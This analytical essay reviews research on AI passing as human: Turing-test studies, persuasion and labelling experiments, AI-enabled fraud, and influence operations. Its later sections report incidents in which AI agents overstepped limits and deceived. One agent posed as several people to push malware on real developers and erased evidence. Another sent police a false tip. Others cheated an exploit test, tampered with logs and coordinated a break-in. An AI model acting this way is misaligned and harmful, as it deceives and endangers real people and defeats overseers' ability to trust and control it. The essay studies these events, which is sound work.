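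Simple computer programs did better than people on most of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into two kinds. It averaged 78% on captions, 81% on objects and 80% on eye movements. In the conversation task it reached 66%, although it saw only one sentence and people saw the whole conversation. It did worse than people on colours.

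Relying on such detectors would be a mistake, though. The classifier had been trained on thousands of labelled answers, an advantage the human judges didn't have. When tested on conversation by AI systems absent from its training examples, it did slightly worse than people. Detectors are always trained on existing machines, and a fraudster can switch to a new one.

How well the machines imitated people had little to do with how well they performed a task. Among the captioning systems, GIT scored higher than BLIP on the usual measures of caption quality, but BLIP passed for human more often. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which a dog is mostly hidden. If people mistake it for a wolf, a machine that also says "wolf" is wrong but imitates people perfectly. In conversation, an older chatbot called BlenderBot passed for human 67% of the time when talking to another machine,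 compared with 64% for pairs of real humans.

They also ran a live test that was closer to Turing's game. Judges questioned a human and GPT-3.5 through a phone app and identified both correctly every time, even when the humans tried to sound like machines. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave itself away by refusing a question on the grounds that it was an AI. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a later LLaMa model whose safeguards they had switched off, the judges made some mistakes, though fewer in longer conversations. The judges had succeeded against GPT-3.5 partly because its developer had trained it to disclose that it was an AI.

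### A face on a video call

On 1 October 2026, Tavus, a company that makes talking video avatars, announced that 48% of people who had a one-minute video call with its new system, Griffin, believed they had been talking to a real person. The company called Griffin the first model to pass the Turing test face to face.

*ИИ научился притворяться человеком настолько хорошо, что за минуту обманул почти каждого второго* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Tavus ran the experiment. The company recruited 54 people in the United States and Europe through an independent research platform and told them they would chat with another participant about their plans for the year. Tavus's system, Griffin, generated the partner's face, voice and words during the call. It could nod while the participant was speaking and stop if interrupted. Afterwards the participants rated how natural the conversation had been and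 how far they trusted their partner. Tavus asked only at the end whether they thought they might have been talking to an AI. Of the 54 participants, 26 hadn't recognised the machine, and more than half had never considered during the call that their partner might be one. In a similar test of the company's previous system, 1 person in 41 had taken it for human.

With so few people, the true figure for Griffin could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%, but even 35% is far higher than 1 in 41.

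Griffin did not pass in the sense that GPT-4.5 did. Tavus's participants had been led to expect a person and had no human to compare Griffin with. Under those conditions nearly everybody would presumably accept a real stranger as human, so a machine that only half of them accept still does much worse than a person.

Tavus's experiment models fraud better than Turing's test does, because scam victims, unlike Turing's judges, aren't told to expect a machine. About half of a small group of unsuspecting people didn't notice within a minute that they were talking to one, which should worry banks that check customers by video. Antipov rightly adds that a ten-minute call or a suspicious participant might have given a different result.

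### The script, the judges and the clock

Some people object that the machines in the text experiments didn't really pass, because a human wrote the prompts that told them how to act. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in a separate trial and picked the combinations that did best. They picked them before the main experiments began, so the selection didn't inflate the win rates, but those rates apply to machines given a good prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions from somebody, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt.

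Whether the script matters depends on the danger we are worried about. A machine that escaped human control and tried to hide among people would have to work out for itself how to seem human. GPT-4.5 did this badly, winning about a third of its games when it was told only to convince the judge. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". GPT-5 played only with the persona, so we can't tell from its score whether newer models are better at working this out.

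A swindler, by contrast, can write a prompt himself, and he doesn't need to be very good at it. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o several prompts. Readers took it for human 30% of the time when the prompt only told it to be persuasive, 64% when it played someone moody and sarcastic, and 84% when it wrote informally with spelling mistakes. So the objection considerably weakens the first worry but barely weakens the second.

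The judges also weren't experts. Jones and Bergen and Rathi and colleagues found no sign that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, did better, but both studies relied on what people reported about themselves. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones. Telling ordinary judges after each practice trial whether they had been right helped only a little, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

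The students' results suggest that shared knowledge may help more than technical knowledge. Students could ask each other about places to eat on campus, and they were better than the online participants at spotting each of the machines. They still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time. Nobody in these experiments stood to lose money by being fooled, and Jones and Bergen suggest that paying judges for correct answers might make them more careful. It probably would, but I doubt it would raise a 27% success rate to a good one.

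Five minutes is very short when a judge has two participants to talk to. The typical conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages, so the judge could ask about four questions. In the 15-minute games, the typical conversation had 22 messages, and the machines still passed. Within those longer games, judges who exchanged more messages did no better than those who exchanged fewer.

Still, there are some hints that more time helps judges. In the five-minute experiments, judges did better against LLaMa in longer games. LLaMa's win rate against online participants was 65% with the short limit and 56% with the long one, although a drop of that size could be due to chance. In the earlier experiment with no time limit, GPT-4-Turbo failed. Jones and Bergen propose tests lasting an hour or several hours, which would better show how well a model could sustain a long deception such as a romance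 scam.

### Why a win rate doesn't measure danger

A machine's win rate does not measure how dangerous its abilities are. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with one set of instructions and 73% with another that added a paragraph about slang, but its knowledge and its ability to write software or make plans were the same both times. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than a program from the 1960s, though it was far more capable.

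These results support the suspicion that passing the Turing test is a poor sign that a machine is about to surpass us. They also suggest that it may become a poorer sign, because people now expect computers to be good at mathematics and chess and so look for humanity elsewhere. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* whose authors want to stop judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. That seems right for anyone trying to find out whether a machine could escape control.

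Imitation does matter for fraud, and the experiments show that a cheap, widely available machine can imitate people. But the 50% mark has no special importance for fraud. A criminal who contacts 100,000 people can make a lot of money if 1% of them believe him, and ELIZA fooled far more than 1% of judges, even though they knew that one of the two players was a machine. The harm depends on how many people a machine contacts, what it asks them for and whether they check before they agree.

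In a Turing test, the judge only gives a verdict. An accountant who gets a message that appears to come from her director probably never wonders whether a human wrote it, which makes her easier to fool than a judge. But she can phone the director before she pays an invoice, which a judge cannot do. The rate at which machines pass as human in these tests might therefore underestimate or overestimate how often they would fool someone like her. To find out, researchers have to give people a task other than guessing whether they are talking to a machine, and see whether they do it more readily for a machine that seems human.

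## Experiments on what a machine gains by seeming human

Researchers can measure how much a machine gains by seeming human if they give everyone the same machine and vary only whether people believe it is human. Most experiments on AI persuasion instead compare how far a machine and human persuaders move people's opinions. The machines do very well, but that could be because people take them for human or because they argue better.

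### Winning arguments

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, politics and similar details. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human without these details and more persuasive with them. With the details, GPT-4 was the more persuasive in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. In an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers withdrew their claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them, because they had made a calculation error.

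Nobody told the participants whether they were debating a human or GPT-4, but about three-quarters of those who faced GPT-4 correctly identified it as a machine. Participants who thought they had faced a machine moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they had faced a human. Perhaps people find it easier to concede to a machine, or perhaps a well-made argument made them suspect that their opponent was a machine. On either explanation, GPT-4 didn't persuade people by seeming human.

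*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, typically for about nine minutes. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The researchers didn't compare models that posed as human with models that didn't, but a model probably doesn't need to seem human to persuade people with facts.

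*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, compared leading models with people who are unusually good at arguing. In the study, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

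In one version of this experiment, the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed. The models normally sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, people rated the models 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. This eliminated their lead over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

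The slower models also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, so a larger loss from saying less could have masked a small gain from seeming human. But if the models persuaded people mainly by seeming human, the slower ones should have been more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

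People may follow a machine's advice more readily than a person's. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 reasoning questions and then let them discuss five of their answers with an adviser. Participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, though this may be only because the AI advisers argued better.

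When participants never learned the right answers, an AI that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded them 48% of the time by the end of five conversations, and an AI that had always been right did no better. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation trusted the unreliable AI only 21% of the time. So people can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out from outside the conversation that it is wrong.

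### Changing only the label

Four experiments come closer to isolating the effect of seeming human, because the researchers kept the messages the same or nearly the same and changed who people thought had written them.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They said the message came from an expert AI, said it came from a human policy expert, or named no author.

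The next two experiments used conversations. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and introduced it as either an AI or an "expert". *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. When presented as human, the chatbot posed as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

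Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured how close people felt to a conversation partner. Students in Germany spent about 15 minutes swapping answers to personal questions with a partner they believed was live. The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand, some from real students and some from a language model playing students. They told participants, truthfully or not, that the partner was a human or an AI.

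| Experiment | People compared | Size of the effect | Extra effect of a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | 9.7 points more support for the policy, averaged over all labels | 1.0 point, which could be chance |
| Boissin and colleagues | 955 | 5 to 10 points less belief | None found |
| Ballot and colleagues | 554 | 7.1 points less belief with an AI label | 5.9 points |
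| Kleinert and colleagues | 334 | Closeness of 3.7 on a nine-step scale with an AI label | 0.45 steps |

Labeling the chatbot as human made it nearly twice as effective, apparently because people saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to be less defensive with a machine.

However, they left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Among the roughly 180 who remained in the human-label group, belief fell by 12.9 points on average. If the 87 doubters had been included and their belief hadn't changed, the average fall would have been about 8.8 points, not far above the 7.1 points for the AI label. Including the doubters gives a fairer measure of what a machine gains by posing as human, because a machine that does this also fails to persuade the people who see through it.

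Boissin and colleagues' experiment has the opposite weakness, since its disguise may have been too weak to reveal a real difference. An "expert" needn't be human, and only 45% of the people in that group clearly wrote about their partner as a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result, though.

Gallegos and colleagues have the firmest result. About nine in ten people believed the label they saw, and the human label's persuasive advantage over the AI label probably lies between −0.8 and 2.9 points. That rules out anything close to a doubling, at least for a short written argument. Older readers were an exception, as they were about three points less persuaded when the argument was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written.

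Earlier studies don't agree either. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which the same arguments were significantly less persuasive when labeled as coming from an AI, and another in which disclosure barely changed the effect of messages tailored to the reader's personality. The effect of disclosure probably depends on the subject. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is involved, and that they have grown warier of AI.

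The label had a clearer effect on closeness, though not a large one. Students who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it and wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198. They still felt about one step closer to it by the end than at the start. Among students who thought their partner was human, those who read the language model's answers to the more intimate questions felt closer to their partner than those who read real students' answers, probably because the model's answers included more details about its invented life.

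Kleinert and colleagues conclude in their title that the AI beats humans "only when labelled as human". Their data don't quite establish the "only", because the AI's lead did not differ significantly between the two labels.

These results suggest that the effect of a human label on a machine's influence is somewhere between nothing and a near doubling, with most of the better evidence towards the lower end. The labels in these experiments also carried little authority, since a journalist in training has no power over anyone. A machine that posed as the accountant's director could give her orders, which would add far more to its influence than merely seeming human, but a human impostor would gain just as much from the director's authority.

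### Hidden purposes and early exits

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among those who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. The notice made no real difference, but it could hardly have made one, since 98% to 99% of people in every group already thought they were talking to an AI. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a bot is more persuasive when people think it is human.

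A third group saw the same notice along with the bot's actual instructions, which told it what to argue for and how to persuade, and told it to hide its goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points. These people didn't quit early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the others, but they silently argued back more and found the bot colder and more manipulative. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that people found a chatbot less persuasive when they were warned that it was politically biased.

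Hiding a machine's purpose may matter more than hiding that it is a machine, and a human disguise can hide both. Someone who learns that the lonely widower they befriended is a chatbot will immediately wonder who set it up and why. None of the label experiments reproduces that situation, because a conversation about student athletes gives people little reason to suspect a motive.

Machines that seem human also keep people in the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges before anyone could go on, but they point out that people in a real campaign could ignore the bot altogether. That freedom might explain a much larger effect in sales. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports that an older large-scale experiment on AI sales by Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the AI's identity cut purchases by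 more than 79%.

Customers who don't want to talk to a machine can hang up, and then it doesn't matter how well it argues. That experiment also tested older technology on people less used to it, so the figure might be much smaller today. And in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, fewer people dropped out when the chatbot was presented as an AI (43%) than when it was presented as an "expert" (48%). Still, seeming human could easily help a machine more at the start of a conversation than in the middle, which is the part the laboratory studies mostly measure.

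### A week of messages

Ten-minute debates tell us little about romance scams, which take weeks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the stage in which the scammer builds trust. The researchers told volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was really a language model.

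The researchers had to do a good deal of work to make their program pass as human. It split long replies into short messages, added typing errors and delays, went offline at night and restarted the conversation after a long silence. The companies that made the underlying models had trained them to say that they were AI, but a one-sentence instruction stopped this. Some participants briefly doubted that their friend was human, usually because the friend knew so much.

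By the end of the week, the 22 people who finished trusted the machine more than the human and had sent it most of their messages. One participant called it "almost addictive". On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the machine's request, and about four (18%) with the human's.

A difference of six people is weak evidence. If everyone who obliged the human also obliged the machine, chance would produce a result this lopsided about one time in 32. If no one obliged both, the figure would be about one in six. The requests also weren't quite the same, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the machine a productivity app. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so criminals with months of practice might have done better.

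The bigger problem is that both partners seemed human, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of disguise. It shows that a disguised machine can match or beat a disguised person at winning trust, which matters a great deal for scams. It doesn't show how many of the ten would have installed the app for a friendly chatbot that admitted what it was. Kleinert and colleagues' results suggest that an honest label would have weakened the bond without preventing it. A third group, given the same program without the disguise, would have shown how much difference the disguise made.

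### The covert test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich tested AI accounts that posed as human outside the laboratory, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

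Sometimes the model worked from the post alone, and sometimes a second model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier writing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots also posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

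According to iAfrica, the team's draft claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that users never raised the concern that an AI might have written them. The second claim is more useful here because it suggests that the AI passed as human for four months among critical readers. But users may have had suspicions that they didn't post.

The comparison with humans is much less reliable. Ordinary users comment casually, often with a joke or a single line, whereas the bots were trying to earn deltas every time. The team didn't run any openly artificial accounts, so even if the bots had a sixfold advantage, we couldn't tell how much of it came from the disguise.

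The invented lives suggest an advantage of seeming human that the label experiments miss. A language model can recite statistics about assault under any label, but it can't testify as a survivor unless people think it is a person. Seeming human may therefore make arguments from personal experience much more persuasive. Researchers could measure this by comparing the same comment with and without the invented life, preferably on a less painful subject.

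The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that critics objected most to the lack of informed consent. According to iAfrica, the team falsely told the models that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The university at first stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

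Researchers can't study covert influence by announcing it, but that doesn't justify what the team did. Gressel and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues also deceived people, but their participants had agreed to take part in a study, learned the truth afterwards and could have their data deleted. The Reddit users had gone to a forum to talk to other people, sometimes about painful things, and had no chance to refuse. A researcher checked the comments for harm before they were posted, but the users had no say in what counted as harm.

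### From a few points to control

These effects fall far short of control over people, and they fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a conversation with a model moved opinions by 12.9 points at first, but by 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. By then, the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A model also raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the model or the canvassers had no detectable effect on what they gave.

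A lasting shift of two points across millions of voters might matter in a close election. It wouldn't let a machine control what those voters did next, and a rival could use the same models to reverse the shift.

Averages may be the wrong measure for recruitment, though. In Yudkowsky's story about the proteins, the machine needs only one person to mix the vials, even if almost everyone else ignores the request. If one stranger in 100,000 would agree to something dangerous, a machine that wrote to a million people would find about ten, but any of the other 999,990 might report it. A good disguise could make more people agree and fewer people suspicious. No experiment so far has measured either effect for a request that involves any sacrifice or risk, and people who would install a free app may not be willing to mix an unknown substance for a stranger.

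Hackenburg and colleagues want future studies to test repeated conversations and higher stakes. To narrow the gap, a trial would need to do both and also hide from some participants that they were talking to a machine. Suppose several thousand consenting volunteers chatted with the same AI agent for three months, and only half knew it was a machine. They would be free to stop replying or to ask a friend for advice. At the end, the agent would ask for something that seemed to be against their interests or the rules but was secretly harmless, such as passing on a supposedly confidential file that the researchers had made up. The researchers would count how many people complied, how many reported the request and how many went on helping after a warning.

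If the disguised agent got many times more help than the openly artificial one, and very few people reported it, the recruitment route would look much more concrete than it does now. That result would still fall far short of showing a danger to the species, since the machine would also need a plan that a handful of helpers could carry out. If the two agents did equally well, the machine's influence would come from its ability to befriend and persuade, and people would be just as vulnerable to a machine that told them what it was.

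## Recorded cases of impersonation and of harm without it

Fraud is the best-counted harm from machines that pose as people. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), scammers use AI to make fake social media profiles and identity documents, copies of voices, and videos of public figures or the victim's relatives.

In 2025 Americans sent the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. According to PPC Land, the center received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with total losses of $20.877 billion. Complaints that referred to AI therefore accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

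These shares depend on what victims noticed. If a grandmother sends money after a call from a cloned voice and still believes the caller was a human impostor, her complaint won't mention AI, so the most convincing imitations are the least likely to be counted. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the figure may be too low. But some victims may blame AI for the work of a skilled human, or mention it only because they bought a worthless investment that was supposedly in AI.

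The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. That doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more profitable, because $632 million of the $893 million lost in these complaints went to investment scams, which cause the largest total losses of any crime the center records.

That leaves $261 million for everything else. The center (IC3) recorded losses of $3 billion from compromised business email, $929 million from romance and confidence scams, and $798 million from people posing as government officials. Even if all of the $261 million came from these three kinds of fraud, it would be less than 6% of their total. Either humans still do most of the impersonating, or most victims can't tell when a machine did it.

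beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's count of $893 million. The federation thinks the true cost of all online crime is about seven times what people report to the FBI, so its AI figure is probably the FBI's count scaled up. If so, it adds no evidence about how often fraudsters use AI.

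### Journalists who don't exist

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. An editor who accepts an article by email often has little except the text to judge the writer by, and a language model can write the text.

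The operators had less success with the public. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

The Russian operators relied more on real people. They ran a research center in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge documents, which they passed off as leaks. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The staff resembled the unwitting helpers in Bostrom's scenario, except that other humans recruited them.

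OpenAI had found similar campaigns earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The institute used the names of real researchers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. In another campaign, the operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants in an influencer's audience and encouraged the influencer to keep criticising the United States. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) calls this a new tactic.

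It is hard to say how much the machines contributed to any of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such operators typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. Propagandists could invent journalists long before they had language models, though writing 100 articles took them longer. The number of articles also does not show how many people read them or changed their minds. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it has caught, and one that managed its fake journalists more carefully might still be running.

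### Companions that nobody mistakes for people

Many people talk to machines as friends without being deceived. In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than other respondents.

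The correlation can't show that AI companions made their users lonely. Lonely people have more reason to look for a companion. Illness or a move to a new town, for example, could also make someone both lonelier and more likely to spend the evening with a chatbot. The companions may even make their users less lonely than they would otherwise be. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for some time, and preferably ask a randomly chosen half of them to give up their AI companions for a few months.

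Most of the young people Gallup surveyed who used AI as a companion also had a strong friendship in person. About 93% of all the young people surveyed had at least one. Even if the other 7% had all used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would have had such a friendship.

The survey doesn't show that companions are harmless either. It is relevant to the worry that people may gradually hand decisions over to machines they are fond of. A third of young people have tried such a relationship, which is a large share, but using a companion is very different from letting it make your decisions.

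### The people Mythos 5 invented

Humans chose to have a machine pose as somebody in the frauds and the influence campaigns, but in July 2026 a model invented people without being asked to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. The institute had left the models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to see the most they could do.

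In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes the worst run. After failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that it believed a machine in the test network was downloading. It chose a project whose developers had no connection to the test and sent them a change with malware hidden inside. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the change.

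The fake accounts posted endorsements, and the agent emailed the developers under false names. The Record reports that when a GitHub user publicly pointed out the malware, the agent removed the evidence from the code's history and claimed the malicious part had got in by accident. It then timed further endorsements to look like independent opinions. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

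The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the 28th and stopped every run within an hour.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. Some of the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, which left the model with little or no chance of succeeding within the rules. It also hadn't been told to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because AISI didn't think models trained to behave well would need telling. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the model behaved this way even with the instructions it needed.

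GPT-4.5 needed a persona prompt to pass for human reliably. Mythos 5 had no such prompt, but it still used the old trick of posing as several strangers who agreed with each other. The trick failed because the maintainer could examine the code without having to decide who was real. However, AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and only narrowly.

### A human taken for a machine

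While posing as several humans, Mythos 5 called the real humans "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The episode would be much less worrying if it had good reason to believe they were. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether it did.

A model working on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malware and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

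But the model gave better answers when the researchers stopped and asked it. After about four additions, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise.

Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often very poor. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was fake. All the bad reasons that the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions helped it finish its tasks. They had no access to the details of that training, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

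Mythos 5 had in effect judged a Turing test and mistaken the human for a machine. In a laboratory, a student who makes that mistake only loses a round of a game, but it may lead an agent to decide that a real person's interests don't matter.

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated challenges to see whether Mythos 5 was unusual. The last column gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

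| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Models from more than one company have created fake identities. Opus 4.8 did so in 27% of its runs, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did too.

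The newer Anthropic models look far better than Mythos 5, but they also flagged possible tests of their behaviour much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of the runs. A model may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated. It might have held back on the real internet.

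### A witness who saw nothing

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had assigned it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which included the claim "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer.

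Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. The police said that the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that nobody knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

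This was probably very different from the impersonation on GitHub. Mythos 5 invented supporters to get its code accepted. Haiku 4.5 had nothing to gain from a murder inquiry, and seems to have filled in the form with what people usually write in such forms. Cohen and Hutter's imitation learner could make the same mistake, since nearly everyone who fills in a tip form is a human with something to report.

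Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several unintended actions that had minimal impact and were much less serious than break-ins by the company's models at other organisations. That seems fair for a single tip, but a tip line that received thousands would have the same trouble as the health ministry with its 1,980 imaginary doctors, even if nobody had meant any harm.

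The other unintended actions that Anthropic lists didn't depend on posing as a person. In those cases, Claude ran commands on a server through a flaw in the server's software, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool.

### A break-in with nobody to fool

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the most serious incident of that summer and had little to do with imitation.

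OpenAI let three researchers from outside AI safety organisations investigate on its premises over six days. Two came from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

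The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored.

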